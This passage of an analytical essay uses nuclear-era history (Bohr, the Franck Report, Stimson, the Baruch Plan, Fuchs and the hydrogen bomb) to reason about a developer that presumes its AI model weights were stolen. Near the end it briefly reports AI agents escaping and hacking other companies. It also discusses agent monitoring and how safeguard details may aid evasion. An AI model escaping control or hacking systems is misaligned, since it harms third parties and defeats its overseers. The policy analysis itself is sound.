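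In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) found a great deal of evidence in psychology and history that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in their beliefs. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people some playing cards with the suit colors reversed. People took longer to recognize these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Once some of them had seen a little evidence that seemed to confirm their first guess, it was very hard to change their minds.

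Jervis didn't think this was always irrational. A well-supported theory should survive a few awkward facts, and governments do deceive each other. But a presumption of theft starts with little support if no theft has occurred, so it should give way more easily to contrary evidence.

Probability theory shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose a developer thinks a theft as likely as not. It expects an impressive release within a year with 80% probability if the rival has its model, and with 60% probability otherwise. A release raises its estimate to

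0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%.

But the chance of a quiet year is then 20% with a theft and 40% without one, so a quiet year must lower the estimate to 33%. The two outcomes can't both be evidence of theft, because their probabilities add up to 100% whether or not there was a theft. A developer can hold itself to this by writing down in advance what it would expect to see if there had been no theft.

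People also notice threats more than reassurance. Jervis remarks that crises and new weapons attract attention, while cooperative acts often look as if nothing is happening. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1955 to the treaty that restored Austria's independence, American officials drew few conclusions from it. A Chinese laboratory that chose not to train a dangerous model would probably attract even less attention.

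### Breaking the loops

Because a rival's intentions are hard to read, Jervis recommended policies that would not fail disastrously if a guess about those intentions proved wrong. They should deter an ambitious rival without frightening a fearful one. He admitted that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

A developer that suspects a theft can investigate quietly before it changes its research plans. It can search its own systems and tell its government what it finds, so that the rival sees nothing to react to. If it finds clear evidence of a theft, it no longer has to presume one, but it learns little if it finds nothing.

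Governments can also ask each other questions in private. Britain often discussed asking Hitler what he wanted, and the United States asked Stalin the same question soon after the Second World War. But a government would deny having stolen a model whether or not it had. Asking would also reveal the suspicion, and perhaps something about how the developer detects intruders.

Spying may sometimes reassure a rival more than diplomacy does. The Soviet Union had well-placed agents during and after the war, and Jervis suggests that both sides may gain if such agents find convincing evidence that the other side is acting out of fear. Similarly, a rival that read a developer's internal messages might learn that the developer was speeding up because it feared a theft. But the rival might instead find plans for domination, and if it knows its access could be a trap, it can't fully trust what it reads.

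Small, reversible steps limit the damage from a wrong guess about the rival. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into smaller ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before going on and loses little if the other cheats. Two governments might start by notifying each other of large training runs, then agree on a short delay before using new models for research, and extend the delay if both comply. A company can take such steps alone, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait. Small steps are less useful if a few months' lead is decisive, because cheating once could then be enough to win. They also don't work for anything that can't be undone, such as releasing weights.

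Both loops weaken if the developer protects its next model whatever it believes about the last one. This prevents a mistaken presumption of theft from causing a real leak. It also lets the developer respond to a suspected theft without speeding up, in a way that a rival is less likely to see as an attack. Tighter security slows research somewhat, can't recover a checkpoint that a thief already has, and may alarm a rival that has been relying on theft to keep up. Washington can tell Beijing that the security isn't meant to hide a faster development effort, but Beijing will have little reason to believe it if American labs are speeding up at the same time.

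## Did the argument that atomic secrets could not last persuade anyone?

The United States led the world in building an atomic bomb, and from July 1945 it was the only country that had one. Between 1944 and 1946, several scientists and officials argued that other countries would soon catch up, so the United States should seek an agreement with the Soviet Union while it was still ahead. They persuaded most of official Washington that the monopoly would end, but far fewer people that this was a reason to cooperate.

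### Bohr's appeal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned of the bomb project when he reached England. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over how to control it.

Bohr gave his reasons in a letter to Roosevelt that September, which a Soviet physics journal later printed in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985). He wrote that physicists around the world had understood the basic principles before the war, and that several countries had begun work on them. Any leaked news of American success, however slight, had probably made those countries try harder. Once Germany fell, the victorious powers would also get whatever German scientists had learned.

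Bohr warned in an earlier memorandum, which he quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), that without an agreement, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He thought the shared danger gave the wartime allies an unusual chance to build trust. But he was asking for a great deal, since by March 1945 he wanted every country to share its scientific discoveries in full and open its major industrial and military plants to international control.

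Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea when they met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, in September 1944. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they agreed to keep the project in the utmost secrecy. They also ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Roosevelt's advisers may not have understood what Bohr wanted. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, described a White House discussion of Bohr in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944). Bush believed Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and have Britain and America use it to keep the peace after the war, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written.

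### A warning that never reached Roosevelt

Bush had his own doubts about an Anglo-American monopoly. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he recorded telling Stimson that such a monopoly might drive Russia into a secret effort and lead to a clash in perhaps 20 years. Bush thought a secret race would be less likely if all countries exchanged their scientific findings.

Bush and James Conant, a chemist who helped run the wartime research, made the case to Stimson in writing on September 30, 1944. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years and warned that an arms race would produce much bigger bombs. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information, but would keep manufacturing and military details secret. They also proposed an international body that could inspect any country's laboratories,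 factories and military sites.

Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) cites two historians who think Bush and Conant wrote the memorandum to correct Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that the monopoly could last. But the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* notes that neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt, who died in April 1945.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, and that the bomb would therefore give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, wanted to push ahead with research and production as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. A committee that Stimson formed in May 1945 tentatively recommended that the United States stay ahead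 in nuclear weapons while seeking political agreements with Moscow.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists led by the physicist James Franck wrote to the secretary of war. In the *Franck Report* (1945), they considered and rejected two ways for the United States to be safe without an agreement.

The first was to keep its discoveries secret. The scientists replied that Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years, however hard the United States tried to hide it. They said the United States could not stop them by buying up the world's uranium either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and it would be reckless to assume that it had no large deposits.

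The second was to build so many bombs that nobody would dare attack. Franck's group thought that greater industrial strength would only give the United States more and better bombs, which couldn't protect its cities from a surprise attack. A weaker rival that feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. Without an agreement, they saw no protection except scattering the country's industry and the people of its big cities, so that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

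The scientists expected a race to start in earnest no later than the morning after the United States first showed that it had the bomb. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome its head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working intensively. They thought the Soviet Union would want an agreement as much as anyone, and that only a lack of trust stood in the way, which would make the situation a trust dilemma. But they didn't want to rely on promises, so they proposed either rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of it.

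Franck's group rejected relying on a lead but still valued having a longer one. If a race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay its start for as long as possible. If the United States did not use or demonstrate the bomb, other countries would join the race reluctantly, without knowing that the weapon worked. The group acknowledged the objection that rivals might already know about the project, a situation that closely resembles presumed theft. In that case, waiting would gain nothing and might create more mistrust.

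Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. But he hadn't grasped how important it would be, according to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) account of the historian David Holloway's work. After the United States used it on Japan, Stalin suddenly found the money and told his chief bomb scientist, Igor Kurchatov, to ask for whatever he liked. This suggests that Franck's group was right to worry about a demonstration even though the secret had leaked. A rival that has stolen a technology may not make full use of it until someone shows what it can do.

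### Stimson changes his mind

Stimson, the best-known advocate of an agreement, came to that position slowly. In May 1945 he compared America's advantages over Moscow, including the bomb, to a "royal straight flush". In July he suggested using the monopoly to make the Soviet state less repressive. By September he had decided that demanding such a change would only cause resentment.

Stimson explained his new position to President Truman in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* (1945). He estimated that the Soviets would get the bomb in four to twenty years, but thought the exact time mattered much less than whether they would then be willing partners. He expected that if the United States went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would become more suspicious and work harder to build their own.

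Stimson proposed that, after consulting Britain, the United States make the Soviets a direct offer. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. It would also put its existing bombs in storage if all three governments promised never to use one without the others' consent. Stimson opposed taking the plan to a large international conference first, because he didn't think the Soviets would take it seriously there.

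He admitted that this was a gamble on the Soviets' good faith and might help them start producing bombs a little sooner. But he thought it would be worse to embitter relations so badly that the two sides could never reach an agreement.

### The cabinet debate

Truman's cabinet discussed the bomb on September 21, 1945. According to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson told the meeting that the United States did not have a secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Six of those present agreed with him. A seventh, Julius Krug, agreed but wanted to wait six months before deciding, and two others supported the delay.

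Three people clearly opposed Stimson. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, feared that the United States would give everything and get nothing. He recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy and then ignored the danger until Japan attacked. Tom Clark, the attorney general, wanted the country to stay militarily strong, and Clinton Anderson, the agriculture secretary, wanted to keep the atomic secret. The minutes don't show any of them claiming that the secret could last forever.

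They were partly objecting to something Stimson hadn't proposed. Truman said he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge and would not give away industrial knowledge. Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, later confirmed in a memorandum also called *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* that Stimson had not recommended revealing how to make the weapons. But the newspapers gave a different impression. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* repeated a New York Times report that Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, had proposed revealing the secret of the bomb to Russia.

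The public also accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites surveys from that September in which about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret and 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long. If both figures describe the same population, at least 60% held both views. These views are consistent, since someone who expects to lose an advantage may still want to keep it for as long as possible.

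Truman took a similar position. On October 3 he told Congress that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign researchers could catch up in time, according to the Truman Library (1945). He called for international control as soon as possible. Five days later he announced that the United States would not tell other countries how to make atomic bombs, the Soviet news agency TASS reported.

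Byrnes raised a better objection than Vinson's. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record him saying on October 23 that any cooperation depended on free inspection. American representatives could hardly travel around Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected travel to be much harder in the Soviet Union. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, had admitted to him that the situation was "pretty bad". Byrnes's argument applies however soon the secret gets out, because even a country about to lose its lead has little use for an agreement it can't check.

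By December, Byrnes had found that having the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with Moscow. He adopted a modified version of a plan by Bush in which the two sides would first share scientific information, then open their facilities to inspection, and give up weapons only at the end. That month Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

### Giving up a monopoly in stages

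Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the work on a detailed American plan. Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote most of it. They thought inspections alone could not control atomic energy, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would know at once and would have plants of their own.

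The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 predicted that the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever the government did, and that international control would only make this happen sooner. It divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities, and considered what a rival would gain from each.

Theoretical knowledge would help a rival avoid dead ends, settle its designs earlier and work on several steps at once. The group thought this might save the rival a year or so, or no significant time. Even with all the theory, the rival would need a major program lasting many years to produce a bomb.

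The United States could therefore reveal its knowledge gradually while keeping its plants and bombs for most of the transition. It would first explain enough for other governments to understand the plan. It would give the new authority the practical knowledge needed to run the mines when the authority took them over. It could withhold knowledge about weapons until the authority began its own weapons research. If the plan collapsed partway, the plants would still be in the United States.

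This was a practical answer to Vinson's fear of giving everything and getting nothing. The United States would first give up what it was likely to lose soonest and keep what was hardest to copy until last.

### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Before presenting it on June 14, 1946, Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as one of the first steps, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

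Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn about the Soviet program and then abandon the process without losing much. Wallace made the same criticism at the time. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch wanted them to show both cards before he decided whether to keep playing.

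Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. Every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months. According to the Department of Energy's *international control*, only then would governments consider how to make sure everyone complied. The United States had the only bombs, so it would have given up its whole advantage before it knew whether the Soviets were building their own.

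News of spying had already made compromise harder. In February 1946, the press reported that Soviet agents had been stealing atomic secrets in North America, and support for international control fell. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that the publicity made it "political suicide" for Truman to trust the Soviets with any plan that gave up the atomic monopoly. Other historians doubt that the spying had so much influence.

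Presumed theft may not lead to cooperation. Even if a leader calmly reasons that secrecy no longer protects anything, voters who learn of a theft may conclude that the thief can't be trusted. A government that wants an agreement might therefore find it easier to propose one before its suspicions become public.

In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviets could still veto it in the Security Council, so it went no further.

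### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

Most historians doubt that it did. Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum, Stalin began a crash program to build the bomb. Stalin did make some concessions on inspection during the talks. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that Moscow seemed to oppose any verification. About two weeks later Stalin publicly endorsed strict international control, and in November he approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, an aim he could have had without expecting or wanting an agreement.

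Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The first statement suggests that Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did. The second would also fit a trust dilemma, in which Stalin refused to hold back because he expected the Americans to keep their weapons. Since Truman never made Stimson's offer, nobody knows for certain how Stalin would have responded.

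Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better American policymaking probably wouldn't have been enough. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors, and to him "scientific exchange" meant getting secrets from the United States. Each side also needed more openness than the other could safely allow. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union that accepted a junior role in the world. They cite a historian's suggestion that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They caution that historians have published much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

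An offer with a poor chance of success could still have been worth making. Suppose that sharing scientific knowledge would have brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year, and that American leaders valued a lasting agreement as much as 50 years of monopoly. The offer would then have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of an agreement by more than two percentage points (1/50). If Stalin would have refused any agreement, the United States would have lost up to a year of its monopoly and gained nothing. It could have lost much more by stopping bomb production while the Soviets continued in secret, so Byrnes was right to insist on inspection.

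### Strike before the monopoly ends

Some people concluded from the same premise that the United States should attack. Anyone who believes a lead is decisive but will soon disappear has a reason to use it quickly. Generals such as Curtis LeMay favored force to stop the Soviets from getting the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviets with war, and one audience member recalled him arguing that America should strike while it still could.

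Truman did not attack the Soviet Union. Americans were tired of war, and a strike would probably have led the Soviets to invade Western Europe. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of its targets were. Zaidi and Dafoe add that overconfidence may have helped keep the peace, because many officials believed the American monopoly would last for years. Officials who presume that a rival has already caught up may be more alarmed, but they also have less reason to strike because they no longer have a monopoly to protect.

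### How good were the forecasts?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Lead lasts three or four years at most | By 1947 or 1948 |
| Groves, spring 1945 | 20 years to a Soviet bomb | 1965 |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the head start | 1948 to 1949 |
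| Stimson, September 1945 | Four to twenty years to a Soviet bomb | 1949 to 1965 |
| Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Profound change within five to twenty years | 1951 to 1966 |

Franck's group came closest to predicting when the Soviets would build an atomic bomb. Groves was wrong by 16 years, mainly because he thought the Soviets lacked high-grade uranium and the industry to process poorer ore. Bush and Conant thought the Soviets could get the uranium, but secrecy rules made it hard for them to challenge Groves. The public trusted Groves most, because people assumed he had seen more secret information than anyone else.

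When Truman announced the Soviet test, he quoted his own words of 1945 and said the government had always taken the possibility into account (Truman Library, 1949). But the test surprised most American intelligence and military planners, who had accepted that the monopoly would end sometime but were not ready for it to end in 1949.

Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs helped the Soviets, so the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't prove that Franck's group was right to expect independent rediscovery. The American government also helped the Soviets by publishing the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project, six days after Hiroshima. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and show scientists what they could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had a passage about an unexpected reactor problem removed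 from the second edition, but the Soviets compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

### Does the argument apply to a stolen model?

Both Bohr and Franck's group thought that other countries would work out the science for themselves, which security could not prevent. But a developer whose weights are stolen may be able to prevent the next theft, so their argument doesn't show that a developer robbed once can't keep anything secret.

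But rediscovery is a bigger problem for AI developers today than it was for the United States in 1945. Franck's group expected a head start of three or four years, while the best Chinese open-weight models have mostly trailed the leading public models by two to six months. A developer can therefore use Stimson's argument for an early agreement without assuming a theft. If its rivals will catch up within months anyway, it gives up little by negotiating now, unless those months would be decisive.

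The distinction between knowledge and facilities also applies differently to AI, because stolen training methods resemble the atomic secrets of 1945 but stolen weights are more like a finished bomb. Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers could promise that the United States would stay ahead during the transition because its plants would stay in place. A developer can't promise to stay ahead of a rival that is already running the same model, but its data centers still give it an advantage in building the next one.

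That advantage depends on keeping chips scarce for the rival, much as Groves counted on a shortage of uranium. Advanced chips are harder to obtain than ore because a country can't find them by prospecting. Still, his mistake is a reason to be cautious about estimates of how long a shortage of one material will delay a determined government.

Franck's case against outbuilding a rival may be weaker for AI. Once a country has enough bombs to retaliate after any attack, more add little, so a follower can become fairly safe without catching up. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop adding to a country's power. If there isn't one, a country that stays ahead could keep gaining from its lead, and racing would make more sense than it did with bombs.

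Stimson could also offer to stop production because the government owned the entire American bomb program. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a president who wanted to make the same offer would first need the power to stop them.

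## What did the United States do when it learned that its bomb secrets had been stolen?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and on February 1, 1950, President Truman learned that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. The United States chose to race to develop a hydrogen bomb, then decided to prepare for production before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. It also tightened secrecy. The Soviet test probably did more than the theft to prompt these decisions. The hydrogen bomb design that Fuchs knew turned out not to work.

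### The first decision came before the news of the theft

Before the Soviet test, the official American forecast in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* reports that American scientists then found the products of an atomic explosion in air samples, and that Truman announced the news on September 23.

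Some officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms, while an atomic bomb splits heavy ones. In November, Lilienthal, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, sent Truman the commissioners' views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). They thought a Super would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They gave it a better than even chance of working and expected it to take at least three years to develop.

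The commissioners also agreed that the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably build a Super about as fast as the United States. Nobody had yet exposed Fuchs, so they had no evidence of theft and were presuming that the Soviets knew the ideas. As in the debates of 1945, they drew opposite conclusions from the same premise. Lilienthal and two others opposed the weapon. Lilienthal thought that the existing American atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, and that starting on the Super would make the world think America had resigned itself to war.

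Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners on the other side, wanted to develop the Super at the highest priority. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that if the Soviets had started some years earlier, they "may be well along to completion". If the United States alone gave up the weapon, the Soviet Union might become the only country to have it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called that outcome "intolerable". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, also favored the weapon and wrote to Truman about the arguments over an all-out "crash" effort.

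Several advisers suggested approaching Moscow first. Strauss and the fifth commissioner, Gordon Dean, proposed secret talks on controlling weapons of mass destruction. If the talks failed, the United States would develop the Super. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who sat on the commission's scientific advisory committee, wanted the United States to give up the Super if the Soviets promised to do the same.

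Truman tried neither approach. On January 31, 1950, he took seven minutes to approve a recommendation to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, at least as far as a test, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). He announced that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman, 1950). Foster later recalled that Truman left the commission and the Defense Department to settle the pace of the work together (*Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*).

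The theft does not seem to have prompted the decision. Fuchs had signed a confession in London four days earlier, but Galison and Bernstein found that Truman heard about him only on the day after the decision. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that three of Truman's senior advisers already knew on January 31. Galison and Bernstein found no evidence from the time to support this, and a good deal against it.

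### How much did the theft change?

News of the confession soon reached the public. Some newspapers announced that Fuchs had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said the leak would save the Soviets "perhaps a year or more". On February 9, reporters asked Truman about the new situation. He said there was no need for a new approach to the Soviet Union and no reason to modify the Baruch Plan, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

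On March 10, Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the bomb, without waiting for scientists to find out whether they could build one. Over the next week, the Atomic Energy Commission barred its employees and consultants from discussing even the unclassified technical aspects of the weapon.

Historians differ on how much the theft influenced the March decision. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) says that it "definitely influenced" Truman. It quotes Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for the weapon, who also thought Fuchs had an important influence. Galison and Bernstein agree that fears about Fuchs helped push Truman, but add that other factors compelled him, including a bleak new military assessment of atomic bombing. They note that the historian David Rosenberg considers such assessments central to Truman's thinking.

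The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950), which dates from between the two decisions, contains little about Fuchs. It covers three hours of discussion on February 27, mostly about the defense of Europe and American morale. When someone asked J. Robert Oppenheimer about the Soviet hydrogen bomb, he replied that if the Soviets had made any progress with Fuchs's information, "they were marvelous indeed". A single meeting of a group working on general strategy can't show why Truman decided as he did. But officials had been discussing a crash program since the Soviet test, and the military had its own reasons for wanting one. The theft seems to have hastened a decision that was already likely.

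The confession should have changed American officials' estimates of Soviet progress less than it did. Strauss had already assumed that the Soviets knew the principle and might be far ahead. The confession showed that they had also received American work on the subject, but that work would help them only if it was sound. Oppenheimer, who knew the field as well as anyone, doubted that it was.

The theft didn't persuade the leading opponents of the bomb either. Strauss planned to show parts of the confession to Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, and expected them to "straighten Bethe out". Bethe still refused to work on the weapon. He agreed to advise the project only after the Korean War began in June, and even then he hoped the bomb would prove impossible to build.

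The public became more interested in negotiating. At the end of January, Americans were almost evenly divided over whether to seek an agreement with Moscow before going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In March, 68% wanted to try for international control first and 23% did not, though more than three fifths expected the attempt to fail. News of Soviet spying had reduced support for international control in 1946, but this time support rose. The polls don't show why, though people may have been reacting to the hydrogen bomb itself, which they had only just begun to hear about.

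Oppenheimer told the February meeting that international control had been an interesting hope in 1945, but there was now "no chance" of it, because the United States had no bargaining points left. This is a serious problem for the argument that a country should seek cooperation once its secrets are gone, because a country that loses its lead has more reason to want an agreement but less to offer. In January 1950, however, the United States could still have offered not to build the Super, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

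### The stolen design did not work

Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos in April 1946, where Teller and others reviewed their plans for the Super. He left the laboratory that June. If he told the Soviets everything he knew, they had the American design as it stood when he left.

That design failed within months of Truman's decision, as Bethe explained in a secret memorandum of May 1952. Hirsch and Mathews obtained a partly censored copy through a freedom of information request. The plan was to use an atomic bomb to ignite one part of a large quantity of hydrogen fuel and let the burning spread through the rest. The fuel was too hard to light, and even if it caught, it would lose heat faster than the burning produced it and go out.

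Adding tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, would make the fuel easier to ignite. But the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant calculated that the bomb needed far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Dean told Congress in November 1950 that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs. The hydrogen bomb program, a response to the theft meant to make the United States stronger, could have left it with far fewer usable weapons.

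Bethe wrote that by the end of 1950 the work had shown that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". In early 1951, nearly five years after Fuchs left, Ulam and Teller came up with the design that finally worked. It relied on compressing the fuel very strongly, and Bethe called it almost the opposite of the earlier one. He thought that if the Soviets had followed Fuchs's information, Americans could only be happy, because the Soviets would have wasted a lot of effort.

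Bethe had opposed the crash program and had an interest in showing that it started from a mistake. His argument also has a gap, because competent Soviet physicists could have found the flaw in the design as quickly as the Americans did. The Americans began with the same wrong design and discovered the problem in less than a year once they made the calculations, so the theft might have delayed the Soviets by months rather than years. Not everything Fuchs passed on was useless, either. German Goncharov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, reported in 1996 that Fuchs had also given Moscow a 1946 scheme for igniting the fuel that was closer to the later design.

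The case still gives a developer two reasons to doubt that a thief has all of the developer's knowledge. The thief lacks whatever the developer has discovered since the theft, and some of what it took may be wrong. The second reason applies much more to stolen ideas, such as a list of experiments that the developer hopes will lead to its next model, than to stolen weights, which already work. Even stolen ideas may be sound. Fuchs also knew how to build the atomic bomb, and Hirsch and Mathews estimate that this knowledge saved the Soviets one or perhaps two years.

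A victim can also try to find out how useful the stolen material is before reacting. Bethe said the decisive calculations could have been done before Truman's decision, because the data were already available. Richard Garwin, another weapons physicist, said the same of an important set of measurements. Truman would then have known that Fuchs had given away a design that didn't work.

But he might also have missed the design that worked. Bethe thought the calculations would have made nearly every scientist give up on the hydrogen bomb, and that the later breakthrough depended a good deal on luck. One lucky step was a choice Los Alamos made while preparing a test for the crash program. The program therefore produced a working weapon even though it began with a false idea of what was possible.

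The Soviets also did have a hydrogen bomb program, whatever it had gained from Fuchs. In August 1953 they tested a device that American analysts judged not to be a true hydrogen bomb, and in 1955 they tested one that was. So American officials could have overestimated the value of the theft and still been right that the Soviets would build the weapon. Nobody can tell from this history whether the Soviets would have held back if Truman had made the offer Fermi and Rabi proposed.

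### Did the American test give the secret away?

The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, on November 1, 1952. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Soviets may have learned more from the test than from Fuchs. The explosion scattered debris through the atmosphere, and a skilled laboratory could have worked out from the mixture of atoms in it that the bomb had strongly compressed its fuel, which Bethe called the "key to the whole business".

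Governments learned about each other's bombs from evidence from their tests. Bush, who had led the review of the evidence from the 1949 Soviet test, said it showed what type of bomb the Soviets had used and something about how they had made it. British scientists told Bethe in 1960 that they had worked out the importance of compression from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. The United States had given them the samples.

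The evidence that the Soviets did the same is much weaker. York thought that without the American test they would "very probably" have taken much longer. Bethe pointed out that they needed three years after Mike to test their own hydrogen bomb, about as long as the British took after studying the Soviet debris. But the Soviets could plausibly have found the idea themselves in three years. Bethe couldn't explain how China had developed a hydrogen bomb so quickly, which suggests that he may have underestimated how easily other countries could build one. He admitted that he couldn't prove his theory about the Soviets, and Hirsch and Mathews acknowledge that they don't know whether the Soviets used the debris.

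Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, contradicted the theory in his memoirs. He recalled that he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow after the Mike test, hoping to find traces of it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. His account confirms that the Soviets wanted to learn from the debris, but not that they succeeded. However, he and his colleagues had some reason to prefer a history in which they made the discovery themselves.

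If the theory is right, racing helped the rival catch up, because the United States couldn't test the weapon without giving other countries a chance to study it. Releasing an AI model similarly exposes it to distillation.

Bush had also wanted to postpone the Mike test so that the United States could first ask the Soviets to agree that neither side would test a hydrogen bomb. Such an agreement would have been "self-policing", because each country could detect the other's explosions from far away. It would have avoided the dispute over inspectors that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan, and it would have kept both sides from proving that a weapon worked, even if they continued to work on designs in secret. Bush believed the test ended any chance of this agreement.

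A ban on training more powerful AI models would be harder to police this way, because a training run leaves no debris that another country could study to learn what the developer has built.

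## Should a developer share safety methods with a rival presumed to run its model?

A developer cannot recall a stolen model, but it may be able to make the thief's use of it less dangerous. The weights contain whatever training put into them, including a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but not the safeguards a developer builds around a model, such as filters that screen its answers and software that monitors its agents. The thief also lacks the developer's tests and list of known faults, unless it stole those too.

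An accident with the stolen model could harm people in any country, including the developer's. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped and hacked into other companies. A thief running a similar model without monitoring might take longer to notice an escape.

The simplest way to share a safety method is to publish it. The developer can then reach an unidentified thief without accusing anyone. Publishing also gives the method to criminals and competitors, so the developer has to consider what they would do with it.

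A developer that presumes a rival has stolen its model has more reason to publish its safety methods, though often not much more. Suppose the developer sees a 47% chance that a rival has its model, and that publishing some tests would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident with the rival's copy, if it exists, from 4% to 2%. Publishing would then lower the overall yearly risk by about 0.9 percentage points. If the chance of theft were only 5%, it would lower the risk by 0.1 points. The tests would also help other developers with similar models, which may justify publishing them even if nobody has stolen anything.

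### What does each method give away?

| Method | What the rival could learn | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and fault reports | How to find dangerous behavior, and where a model fails | Usually small, except for techniques that draw out a model's best performance |
| Misuse safeguards | How to filter requests, answers and training data | Small, though the details may help people evade the filters |
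| Alignment training | How to make a model behave as its developer intends | Can be large |
| Interpretability tools | How to trace what happens inside a model | Uncertain |
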